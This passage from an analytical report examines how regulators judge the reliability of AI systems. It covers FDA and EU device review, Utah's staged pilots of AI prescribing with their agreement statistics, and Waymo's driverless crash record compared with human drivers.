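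The FDA's requirements for retinal software include no such sampling and no failure rate that would end the permission. The agency requires extensive evidence before sale and much less after it. IDx-DR had been on the market for more than seven years when, in September 2025, the FDA asked the public for practical ways to measure how AI devices perform in real use (Malek, *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*).

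### Europe's notified bodies

In the European Union, private organisations called *notified bodies* do much of the work that the FDA does in the United States. National authorities designate and supervise them. A maker of diagnostic software hires one to examine its technical evidence and audit how it develops and monitors its products. If the notified body is satisfied, it issues a certificate, and the maker can put the CE mark on the device and sell it throughout the Union.

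The maker chooses and pays the notified body, which gives that body a reason to be quick and accommodating. The FDA also charges fees, but a company that dislikes its judgement cannot choose another regulator instead. But authorities can strip a careless notified body of its designation, and notified bodies regularly audit the makers they have certified.

The European system is also less transparent. Anyone can read in the FDA's summary that IDx-DR missed 25 of 198 sick patients and how the agency justified accepting that. Notified bodies do not normally publish anything comparable for such software, so a doctor or rival company would find it hard to tell what threshold these bodies applied.

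### Decision-support software and generative AI

The FDA doesn't review every medical AI. A 2016 law excludes some software that advises health professionals, if they can check the basis for its recommendations and so don't have to rely primarily on them. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. Software that analyses medical images, such as IDx-DR, doesn't qualify.

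In January 2026 the agency loosened this interpretation. It had previously treated software that gave a single recommendation, rather than a list of options, as a device. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the agency now will not enforce its rules against such software where only one option is "clinically appropriate", a term it does not define. The agency also dropped its statement that software for time-critical decisions is a device, according to the National Law Review. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that the agency made these changes without seeking public comment, and that the commissioner wanted to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

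Makers of excluded software do not have to meet a reliability threshold or show the FDA an error rate, because a doctor is supposed to catch the errors. This works badly in an emergency, when the doctor may have a minute to act and a single recommendation on the screen. The new guidance treats those conditions more leniently.

Generative AI, which composes its own text or images, poses a different problem because a chatbot can receive almost any question and give almost any answer, whereas IDx-DR analyzes four photographs and returns one of a few fixed results. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which sets no policy, and invited comments until October (FDA, 2026). The agency has received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

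The FDA suggests judging risk by how much the software does on its own and how bad the consequences of a wrong output would be. It would then test a device somewhat as medical schools test students, with an exam on clinical knowledge, analysis and safety, followed by work on real or simulated patients, possibly without affecting their care at first. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thinks this is mostly familiar testing under new names, and that the difficult parts will be sample sizes and statistics, on which the agency asks for advice.

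The FDA suggests comparing a device with either a panel of qualified clinicians or a "median clinician in practice", as quoted in Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). If the panel's consensus defines the right answer, no device can outperform the panel. A median clinician could be a very low standard, since two of the three studies of ophthalmologists found that they missed about two-thirds of retinopathy cases. IDx-DR had to meet fixed performance thresholds well above that.

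The agency also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards, such as repeated exams and clinicians' reviews of sampled outputs. This form of staged permission makes sense only if the monitoring can detect missed cases and the FDA is ready to withdraw a product. The record with retinal software gives little reason to trust the monitoring. Lenz adds that the FDA has offered similar bargains for other devices but has been reluctant to make them in practice.

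The acceptable uncertainty should also depend on what the device does. MedTech Dive reports the paper's example that software that prescribes antibiotics for a sore throat may carry a different risk from software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Utah has begun to allow autonomous prescribing under state law.

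## Utah's pilots of AI prescribing

Utah is running pilots in which AI systems prescribe medicine, which American law otherwise reserves for licensed professionals. Doctronic's system renews doctors' existing prescriptions, and Nolla Health's, which started in October 2026, writes first prescriptions for acne. Both pilots use *staged permission*, in which a regulator lifts a restriction in steps and uses the record from each step to decide whether to allow the next. Doctors approve every prescription at first, then check prescriptions after the AI issues them, and finally check only a sample.

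### How Utah waives a rule

The state legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Office can relax a state rule for one company, one product and one set of tasks, for up to 12 months at a time. The agency that enforces the rule must sign the agreement, and in medicine that is usually the Division of Professional Licensing. In Doctronic's agreement, the Division promised not to enforce the rules against prescribing without a licence. The Office can end an agreement at any time, and patients keep their right to sue.

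A company may propose its own safety benchmarks. Outside clinicians review the proposal, and the Office and the Division decide what goes into the agreement. The company then reports its results every month, and the Office is legally required to audit them. The Office and the Division are therefore the certifiers. Neither sells or uses the product, so they are more independent than the Pentagon is when it approves its own weapons. However, the Office's official objectives include fostering innovation as well as protecting the public.

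### Doctronic's renewals

To renew a prescription, a patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle and answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. Doctronic's software checks the answers against a national database of dispensed prescriptions. It then either sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the request to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new medicine, change a dose or renew controlled substances. The first approved list had 192 medicines, from vitamins to blood thinners.

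The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the steps for Doctronic. Its title calls it a draft, but all three parties had signed it by late October 2025. The table compares these steps with those for Nolla Health, as described by the Office and by ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

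| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor approves each prescription in advance | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| A doctor checks each one afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 500 patients |
| A doctor checks a sample | 5% to 10% every month | Every week |
| Pass mark for moving on | Rate of agreement with doctors, with no figure | At least 95% agreement, and no missed "hard stops" |

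Doctronic offered as evidence a study, co-written by both of its founders, of 500 urgent-care video consultations. The AI's treatment plan matched the doctor's in all but four cases (99.2%), and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. But people go to urgent care with new complaints, while the pilot covers long-term medicines for chronic conditions. The study therefore did not match the pilot's operational profile, and could not show how often the software would renew a medicine that a patient should stop taking.

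In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The reviewing doctors, who worked for Doctronic, agreed with 91% of those recommendations and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, and doctors thought it had been too cautious in 31% of these. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* calls the sample small but does not give its size.

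Doctronic's AI agreed with the doctors on 85% of requests. A program that approved every request would have agreed with them on about 74%, assuming the doctors would have renewed every prescription where they found the AI too cautious. Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That would help patients whom it now turns away for no good reason, but it would probably also approve more renewals that a doctor would question. The record from before the change would not show how many.

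After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk of each disagreement between the AI and a doctor, and rated none worse than "minor-to-moderate". The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

### Nolla Health's acne prescriptions

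Nolla's AI treats only adults with mild to moderate acne. Patients upload photos of their faces and answer health questions, and the AI chooses from a short list of creams and gels. A *hard stop* is a condition, such as pregnancy or severe acne, that must block the AI from prescribing.

The Office's account of the steps differs from the one in ASCO AI in Oncology. According to the Office, two independent doctors must approve each early prescription, and later stages have weekly reviews and then a monthly sample of at least 10%. A severe adverse event immediately pauses autonomous prescribing and brings back full review by doctors. Neither the Pentagon's directive nor the FDA's rules for retinal software include such a trigger for withdrawal, though this one depends on somebody noticing the harm and connecting it with the prescription.

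Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in real cases, according to ASCO AI in Oncology. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before launch (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). If the 96% comes from those cases, they could include up to 400 disagreements. An independent dermatologist would learn more about uncommon mistakes from grading those disagreements by severity than from the first 100 patients.

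### What the counted cases can show

The table applies the rule of three to the pilots' review stages and also gives the chance that reviewers would come across at least one error if errors occurred at a given rate.

| Prescriptions reviewed | Upper bound if all are clean | Chance of seeing an error that occurs once in 100 | Chance of seeing an error that occurs once in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
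| 100 | 3% | 63% | 0.5% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 92% | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 99% | 2.5% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | Over 99.9% | 6% |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | Over 99.9% | 95% |

The stages are long enough to expose common mistakes, such as misreading the dose on one bottle in 100, but they provide almost no information about a harmful drug interaction that occurs once in 20,000 prescriptions. Even if doctors find no errors in 500 cases, the true error rate could be 120 times the rate of that interaction. Ruling out a rate of one in 20,000 would take about 60,000 reviews with no errors. Once doctors check only one prescription in ten, the AI would have to issue about 600,000 prescriptions to get that many reviews.

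The sample that tests Nolla's rule against missed hard stops is smaller than it appears. If 2% of patients have a condition that should block a prescription, only ten of 500 patients would have one. Software that blocked the prescriptions of all ten could still miss up to 26% of such patients.

Testers can check whether the software catches known interactions without waiting for real patients. A list of 192 medicines contains 18,336 possible pairs, and a tester could invent a patient for each one. This would show whether the software recognises each dangerous pair, but not whether real patients mention everything they take. According to the Office, outside auditors already stress-test the safeguards in pilots like Nolla's.

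### A short list of low-risk medicines

Limiting the AI to a short list of mild medicines reduces the harm from each error, so the AI can err more often than a doctor and still do less harm than the restriction. As in the X-ray example, its error rate can exceed a doctor's by up to the restriction's harm per case divided by the harm from one error.

Suppose that a patient loses the equivalent of a tenth of a day of healthy life by waiting for a doctor. If a wrong acne cream causes two days of sore skin, the AI can make mistakes in an extra 5% of cases, compared with a doctor, before the harm outweighs the benefit of avoiding the wait. Sixty cases without a mistake would show that its error rate is below 5%, so Nolla's first 100 would be more than enough. If a wrongly renewed blood thinner takes away 500 days of healthy life on average, the limit is one extra mistake in 5,000 cases. Showing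 an error rate that low would take 15,000 cases without a mistake, but Doctronic's two stages of full review cover only 1,250 patients.

A delay is also more dangerous with a blood thinner, since a patient who runs out may have a stroke. If waiting for a doctor caused one patient in 1,000 to lose a further 500 days, the allowance would rise to about one in 800, and 2,500 clean cases would be enough. The Office cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans a year die because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. Doctronic attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, in which it includes cost. Faster renewals could prevent only some of those deaths, and the pilot has not yet shown how many.

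The state has removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills, from Doctronic's list. The software must now complete 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines, rather than 250 overall, before that group can move to the second stage. This prevents a long record with allergy pills from qualifying blood thinners for that stage. But the state now counts prescriptions instead of patients, and several renewals for one person are not independent trials. Doctronic reports that many people return for a second or third prescription.

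The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) also proposed questions about bleeding before each renewal of certain blood thinners, a visit to a doctor after about 90 days, and a recent blood test for patients on chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug. The blood test is hard to reconcile with the memorandum's statement that the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

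### Doctors as the yardstick

Both pilots measure the AI's performance by how often doctors agree with it. In Doctronic's results, the first doctor questioned 9% of the AI's recommendations. A second doctor reviewed those and in most cases thought the first was wrong to ask for more information. Counting approval by either doctor raised agreement from 91% to 97%.

This method can only raise the score, because no second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first doctor had approved. The first doctors questioned 9% of renewals, and the second doctors agreed with them on about 3% of all renewals. If the second doctors had read every case and also questioned 9%, they would have objected to another 6% of renewals that the first doctors had approved. Both doctors would then have approved only 85%.

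On the same assumption, two doctors would disagree in 12% of cases, slightly more often than a doctor disagreed with the AI. Similarly, slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* report that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with one another. A disagreement is therefore weak evidence that the AI was wrong. When the two diagnoses differed in the urgent-care study, experts preferred the AI's in 36% of cases.

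Utah set much stricter thresholds for Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric medicines. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with the AI in more than 98% of the first 250 cases and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic would miss the first threshold at either 91% or 97% agreement. Legion's list of medicines is narrower and its cases may be easier, but if careful doctors often disagree with each other, an AI can reach 98% only when its reviewers defer to it. The first threshold allows up to four disagreements, so an AI that doctors would disagree with 2% of the time in the long run has a 44% chance of passing.

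The Office says doctors commonly approve renewals out of habit. A doctor covering for colleagues often works through a queue of requests with limited review of each patient's recent tests, although precise national data are lacking. The Office therefore argued against making Doctronic obtain every patient's full medical record, because many existing renewals do not meet that standard either. It recommended that the company encourage patients to share their records but let them decline. This standard compares Doctronic with an ordinary, hurried doctor rather than a careful one. The Office concedes in its memorandum that missing information matters most in chronic disease, which is what Doctronic treats.

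A doctor in the pilot also judges each renewal on the information the AI has gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new medicine and the database does not show it, the doctor and the AI will probably make the same mistake and count as agreeing. Missed mistakes also raise the rule of three's upper bound on the error rate. If reviewers catch only half of the mistakes, finding none in 500 cases gives a bound of 1.2% instead of 0.6%.

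The state could measure how much the reviewing doctors defer to the AI by planting unsafe renewals among the real ones and counting how many they catch. It could also ask some doctors to decide before they see the AI's recommendation.

### Objections from doctors

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the Office on 20 April, urging it to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. The board's members had learned of the pilot only once it was running. They argued that every renewal requires a fresh clinical judgement, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on an outdated treatment for years.

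The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that medical professionals had vetted the pilot, that a doctor still approved every renewal, and that the board's role was advisory. The doctor's approval addresses the argument for stopping the pilot immediately, but not the objection to its later stages. Relations have since improved, and the board and the Office now have a joint working group. Board members also took part in developing Nolla's pilot.

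The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and students, argued in June that agreement rates alone do not show that an AI is safe to use independently. It warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too readily, and opposed autonomous renewals without independent evidence of safety. A good enough trial could answer most of these objections. But the College also holds that AI should complement doctors' judgement and not replace it, and even a flawless AI prescribing on its own would not meet that condition. Utah has begun an independent evaluation of Doctronic's results.

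Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, found the contract unclear about who is accountable when an error injures a patient, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Doctronic's terms of service claimed that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May the Office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the damages limit for renewals in the pilot. The Office now requires companies to carry insurance against malpractice claims or set aside their own funds to cover them. A company that pays for its errors has a reason to look for rare ones, which the review stages are too short to reveal.

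### Federal authority

States license doctors, while the FDA regulates medical devices, and an AI that prescribes could fall under either authority. Doctronic's executives consider their system part of the practice of medicine. They would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). An article in the New England Journal of Medicine, quoted by Public Citizen, concluded that the chatbot "should probably be considered a device", and Penn LDI, a health policy institute, reached the same conclusion from the FDA's guidance.

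The case for treating Nolla's system as a device looks at least as strong. The AI analyses photographs and, after the first stage, prescribes without a professional's prior approval, so the exclusion for decision-support software probably does not cover it. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, pointed out that a state can waive only its own rules.

The Office replies that its agreements do not affect the FDA's authority, and Doctronic's agreement makes the company responsible for any federal permits it needs. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). If the agency changed its mind and asked for the kind of evidence it required for IDx-DR, the companies would need to compare their systems with something more reliable than a reviewing doctor's opinion.

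## Waymo's crash record and how many miles are enough

The reviews in Utah's pilots cover hundreds of prescriptions, far too few to reveal an error that occurs once in 20,000. Driverless cars raise the same problem on a larger scale, because road deaths are extremely rare per mile. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated that driverless cars would have to travel at least 275 million miles to prove that they are as safe as human drivers. Waymo, a driverless taxi company, has now driven almost that far with nobody at the wheel.

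### From 275 million miles to billions

In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. Driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. That distance comes from the rule of three, which here means dividing 3 by the 2013 death rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover it.

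Only a car much safer than human drivers is likely to cover 275 million miles without a death. A car 20% safer would have a 9% chance. To show that such a car is safer, testers would have to let it drive until there were enough deaths to compare its death rate with the human rate.

Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the safer car about 43. A count that averages 43 typically varies by about 6.6, the square root of 43. To show with 95% confidence that the car is safer, the gap between it and human drivers has to be at least 1.645 times that, or about 11 deaths, which is the gap here. But half the time the car will have more deaths than its average and fail the test. Raising its chance of passing to 80% takes 11 billion miles.

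| What testers want to show about deaths | Miles needed | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| The car is no worse than humans, if nobody dies | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| The car's death rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| A car that is 20% safer is safer than humans | 11 billion | 500 years |
| A car that is 5% safer is safer than humans | 215 billion | Nearly 10,000 years |

The required distance rises so fast for smaller improvements because the gap in crash counts grows in proportion to the miles driven, while chance variation grows with their square root. Detecting an improvement a quarter as large therefore takes at least 16 times the distance.

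It takes far fewer miles to show that a car is safe on less serious outcomes. Kalra and Paddock found that 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that a car is no worse than humans on reported injuries, and that 1.6 million would be enough for reported crashes. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*, suggested judging driverless cars by crashes, because they will still have the seat belts and airbags that stop a crash from becoming fatal. This works if a driverless car's crashes are no deadlier than a person's. A car that avoided almost every minor bump but occasionally failed to see a pedestrian would look safer by this measure than it was.

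*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, which reworks the RAND problem, points out that nobody would build a self-driving car without other reasons to think it safe, and that road miles add to that earlier confidence. It still finds that strong safety claims are hard to prove.

### Waymo's results

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, with smaller totals in Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes its cars had with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It counts every crash in which one of its cars made contact with a vehicle, person or object, regardless of fault, unless the Waymo car was parked in a valid space.

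| Outcome of the crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85% to 99%) |

These counts and intervals are calculated from Waymo's published rates and percentages, and they assume the human rate is exact. That rate has little sampling error because it is based on billions of miles, but the human data may be biased, which the intervals don't account for.

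Waymo's advantage varies by type of crash. The next table covers crashes with any reported injury.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% (94% to 98%) |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% (36% to 58%) |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% (84% to 97%) |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% (90% to over 99%) |
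| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% (69% to 91%) |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% (74% to 94%) |
| Follows an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% (37% to 73%) |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% (63% to 92%) |

Rear-end crashes make up about a sixth of the injury crashes expected from human drivers but almost half of Waymo's. In most of Waymo's rear-end crashes, another driver probably hit the Waymo car, since Waymo's cars seldom hit the vehicle in front. A careful driver can prevent only some of the crashes that other people cause.

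Waymo's researchers used the same methods in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles. They also found that the largest reduction was in intersection crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage figures. It notes that its results agree with Waymo's, because a type of crash that falls faster than the total also becomes a smaller share of it. However, comparing shares cannot show whether the total fell.

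### How the human benchmark changes the result

Waymo has to report nearly every crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, but human drivers often don't report theirs to the police. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises its estimate of the human injury rate. It doesn't adjust the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse on those two measures.

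The company also takes its human data from crash records in the counties where it operates, and excludes motorways because its cars had driven few miles on them. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since crashes are more frequent in dense areas. The resulting benchmark for human drivers is 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's rates in the two cities differ much less, at 0.56 and 0.67.

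The comparison with human drivers also depends on whether you count crashes or crashed vehicles. The average American crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so in 2022 there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Waymo's figures count each of its cars that crashes, so the fair comparison is with crashed vehicles. Counting crashes instead would understate how often human drivers crash by about 40%.

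| Human benchmark for injury crashes | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|
| As published | 82% |
| No correction for unreported crashes | 74% |
| Crashes instead of crashed vehicles | 68% |
| Phoenix rate applied everywhere | 65% |
| San Francisco rate applied everywhere | 90% |

Waymo's advantage remains after each of these changes, including those that make the comparison less fair. Combining the three unfavourable changes would reduce it further, but there is no good reason to do so.

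Waymo cannot adjust its comparison with human drivers for the time of day, though crash rates are higher late at night, and none of its five cities gets much snow. Its cars also sometimes travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as crashes that caused injuries. Human staff can advise the cars remotely in confusing situations, so the crash record reflects the performance of the cars and staff together.

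### An outside check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, addressed the reporting problem by removing minor incidents from the driverless figures instead of adjusting the human ones. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of 736 crashes on public roads involving several companies' automated cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22%.

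Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. That is 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had, with an interval of roughly 59% to 75%. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, close to Waymo's own estimate. The cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into them only 40% less often.

Results by city were more uneven. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where Waymo drove few miles. The benchmark probably explains part of the smaller reduction in San Francisco, because the researchers used an average for the whole urban area without giving extra weight to the dense districts where Waymo drove. They also counted crashes without injuries, in which Waymo's advantage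 is smaller.

This check is only partly independent. Companies have to report crashes but not miles, so Teoh and colleagues relied on Waymo's mileage figures. They could not calculate a crash rate for any other company because none published enough data. They also call their method unsustainable, since three people cannot keep reading every report as fleets grow. The institute's president, David Harkey, said the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

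### Injuries and deaths

The evidence that Waymo's cars reduce injuries is strong. Two groups handled unreported crashes in opposite ways, and both found a reduction of about 80%. The result comes from ordinary streets in a few warm American cities, so it is weak evidence about motorways, snow or other companies' cars.

Waymo's crash record cannot yet show whether its cars reduce deaths. Waymo says that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result and does not report deaths separately. Even if nobody had died in 271.3 million miles, the upper confidence bound would be 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, about the national rate for human drivers. At least one crash involving a Waymo has been fatal. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car.

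Waymo's cars were in three crashes with a serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal, unless police reports that Waymo could not obtain conceal others. With one fatal crash the upper bound is 1.7 per 100 million miles, and with three it is 2.9. At the national rate, about three people would have died over this distance. (That rate covers all vehicles on all roads, including motorways, so the comparison is rough.)

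The 95% drop in serious crashes is still a reason to expect fewer deaths. In simulations of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. But Waymo ran those simulations itself, and a simulated driver may not react as a real one would.

RAND's multi-billion-mile figures apply to cars that are only a little safer than human drivers. If Waymo's cars were in 80% fewer deadly crashes than human drivers, a test of about 580 million miles that allowed up to two deaths would be enough to show with 95% confidence that the cars are safer. They would have an 87% chance of passing it. The fleet drove about 50 million miles in three months in spring 2026, and at that pace the test would take just under three years.

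### New software and old miles

Few versions of the software will stay in use for three years. Waymo pools the miles from all its versions, and defends this by pointing out that researchers pool several manufacturers' systems in studies of automatic emergency braking. Pooling is fine for finding out whether a technology has helped so far but, as with Claude, old results are only indirect evidence about a new version.

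This matters more for rarer failures. The fleet now drives 5 million miles in about nine days. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 19 injury crashes and Waymo's cars three or four, so a new version no safer than human drivers would soon be noticeable. For serious injuries, the fleet would need about 14 million miles without one, which takes a little under four weeks. For deaths, it would need 275 million miles without one, which takes 16 months.

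The latest figures suggest that Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers has not declined recently. Waymo had reported about 156 injury crashes by the end of March 2026, and the next three months added about 27. Human drivers would be expected to have roughly 160 over the same miles, so Waymo had 83% fewer, almost the same reduction as before. Waymo's injury crashes per mile fell by a quarter, but the human benchmark for the added miles also fell by about a fifth, perhaps because the cars were driving on easier streets. In San Francisco, the benchmark fell from 7.25 to 6.71 injury crashes per million miles between the two updates.

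Before releasing new software, Waymo tests each version against its own acceptance criteria, which Waymo (2026) says it has published, and writes a *safety case*, a structured argument that the remaining risk is reasonable. Regulators decide whether the company may operate, but Waymo itself normally certifies each update. It does not use its crash record to decide whether to release an update, but the record is evidence that this process has worked so far.

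### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights flash, because children may be crossing the road. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars because they could drive past a stopped bus. The school district in Austin had recorded about 20 violations that school year, some after Waymo had updated the software to fix the problem. Waymo said that nobody had been hurt and that its cars hit far fewer pedestrians than human drivers, but accepted that its cars should perform better around buses.

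Waymo's crash statistics do not cover this failure, since a car that passes a stopped bus without hitting anyone has not crashed. The overall record is good evidence that such faults have not caused many injuries, but it is weak evidence of how dangerous this one was, because the fault does harm only if a child steps out at the wrong moment. Measuring the danger would require counting how often the cars met a stopped bus and how often they failed to stop, then doing the same for human drivers.

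Unlike one driver's carelessness, a software fault affects every car that runs the same version, but a successful repair also reaches the whole fleet at once.

Teoh and colleagues note that the National Transportation Safety Board is investigating a crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that the child ran out from behind a tall vehicle and that its car braked from 17 miles per hour to under 6 before hitting the child. It estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour.

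### Average drivers and careful ones

In that reply, Waymo used a stricter benchmark than in its crash statistics, which compare its cars with an average that includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo defends that average as the right measure of whether its cars improve on the status quo. This is fair if the question is how many people get hurt. But a passenger choosing between a taxi and a driverless car wants to know whether the car is safer than a sober professional driver, and there is no good public data on taxi crashes per mile.

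Waymo compares its software in simulation with a driver who is unimpaired and has "eyes on the conflict". It cannot turn this comparison into a crash rate because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that condition. RAND's figures can be used to estimate a rough lower limit on the death rate for such drivers. Alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%. If all of those crashes disappeared and none involved more than one factor, the death rate would fall from 1.09 to about 0.51 per 100 million miles. The true rate for careful drivers is probably between those two figures, since the factors overlap and did not cause every crash in which they were present. At a rate of 0.51, the minimum number of test miles without a death rises from 275 million to about 590 million.

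The choice of human comparison group no longer determines whether Waymo's cars have the better injury record. If careful drivers had half as many injury crashes as average ones, Waymo's cars would still have 64% fewer than the careful drivers. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's insurance claims for injuries were 92% lower than those for all human-driven vehicles and 90% lower than those for models from 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment.

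A regulator could instead require a fixed margin, such as half the average human rate. This allows for errors in the benchmark and is easy to check. Waymo's cars would meet it for injuries, because the top of the interval for their injury rate is 21% of the human rate. A strict margin is very hard to prove for deaths, because showing that the death rate is at most a fifth of the human rate would take almost 1.4 billion miles without a death.

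Any human benchmark also changes over time. The American traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better vehicles. A threshold tied to the current average, unlike a fixed one, would become stricter as human-driven cars improved.

### The case for admitting slightly safer cars

*The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, argued against waiting for self-driving cars to be nearly perfect. It modelled what would happen if regulators allowed them on the road when they were only marginally safer than human drivers, or waited years for much safer ones. Waymo cites the report's conclusion that releasing the cars earlier could prevent more harm.

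Suppose, for example, that 33,000 people a year die on the roads and driverless cars could take over a tenth of all driving. Cars that are 10% safer than human drivers would save 330 lives a year, and cars that are 90% safer would save 2,970. If reaching 90% takes ten years whether or not the cars are released now, releasing them now saves 3,300 people in the meantime. If experience on the road also brings the safer cars five years sooner, that saves another 2,640 people a year for five years, or 13,200 in total. In the formula for setting a threshold, the loss of this learning is part of the harm the restriction does. If the benefit from learning is large enough, it could even justify allowing cars that are at first slightly less safe than human drivers.

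The same example shows how the argument can fail. If a shocking early crash led governments to stop the cars and delayed the safer ones by five years, nearly 15,000 people who could have been saved would die, far more than the 3,300 saved by the early release. Teoh and colleagues describe how single crashes have already reduced public confidence and led to the end of two companies' programmes. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a car from General Motors' Cruise later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The case for early release therefore depends mainly on whether it speeds up progress or provokes a backlash, and much less on the initial 10%.

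Slightly safer cars may also fail to help the people who use them. If careful drivers have a death rate of 0.51, one who switches to a car 10% safer than average nearly doubles their risk. Cheap, convenient rides also encourage people to travel more, and an 11% increase in travel would cancel the benefit of a car that is 10% safer. Waymo suggests that travel would have to grow by more than 80% to cancel the benefit of its cars, but this understates the increase needed. Its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, so people would have to travel more than five times as far to cancel the benefit.

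The hardest objection is that nobody could verify that a car is 10% safer than human drivers. By RAND's formula, it would take about 51 billion miles of driving to show that such a car is safer at all. A regulator who approved a car based on a few million test miles might be approving one that is 10% more dangerous than human drivers.

Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot programmes and rules that change as evidence comes in, which amounts to staged permission. This limits the danger because the cars drive few miles at first. Waymo's cars drove 74,000 miles without a driver in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million there in 2024. Even if the 2020 cars had been ten times as deadly as human drivers, the chance of a death that year would have been less than 1%.

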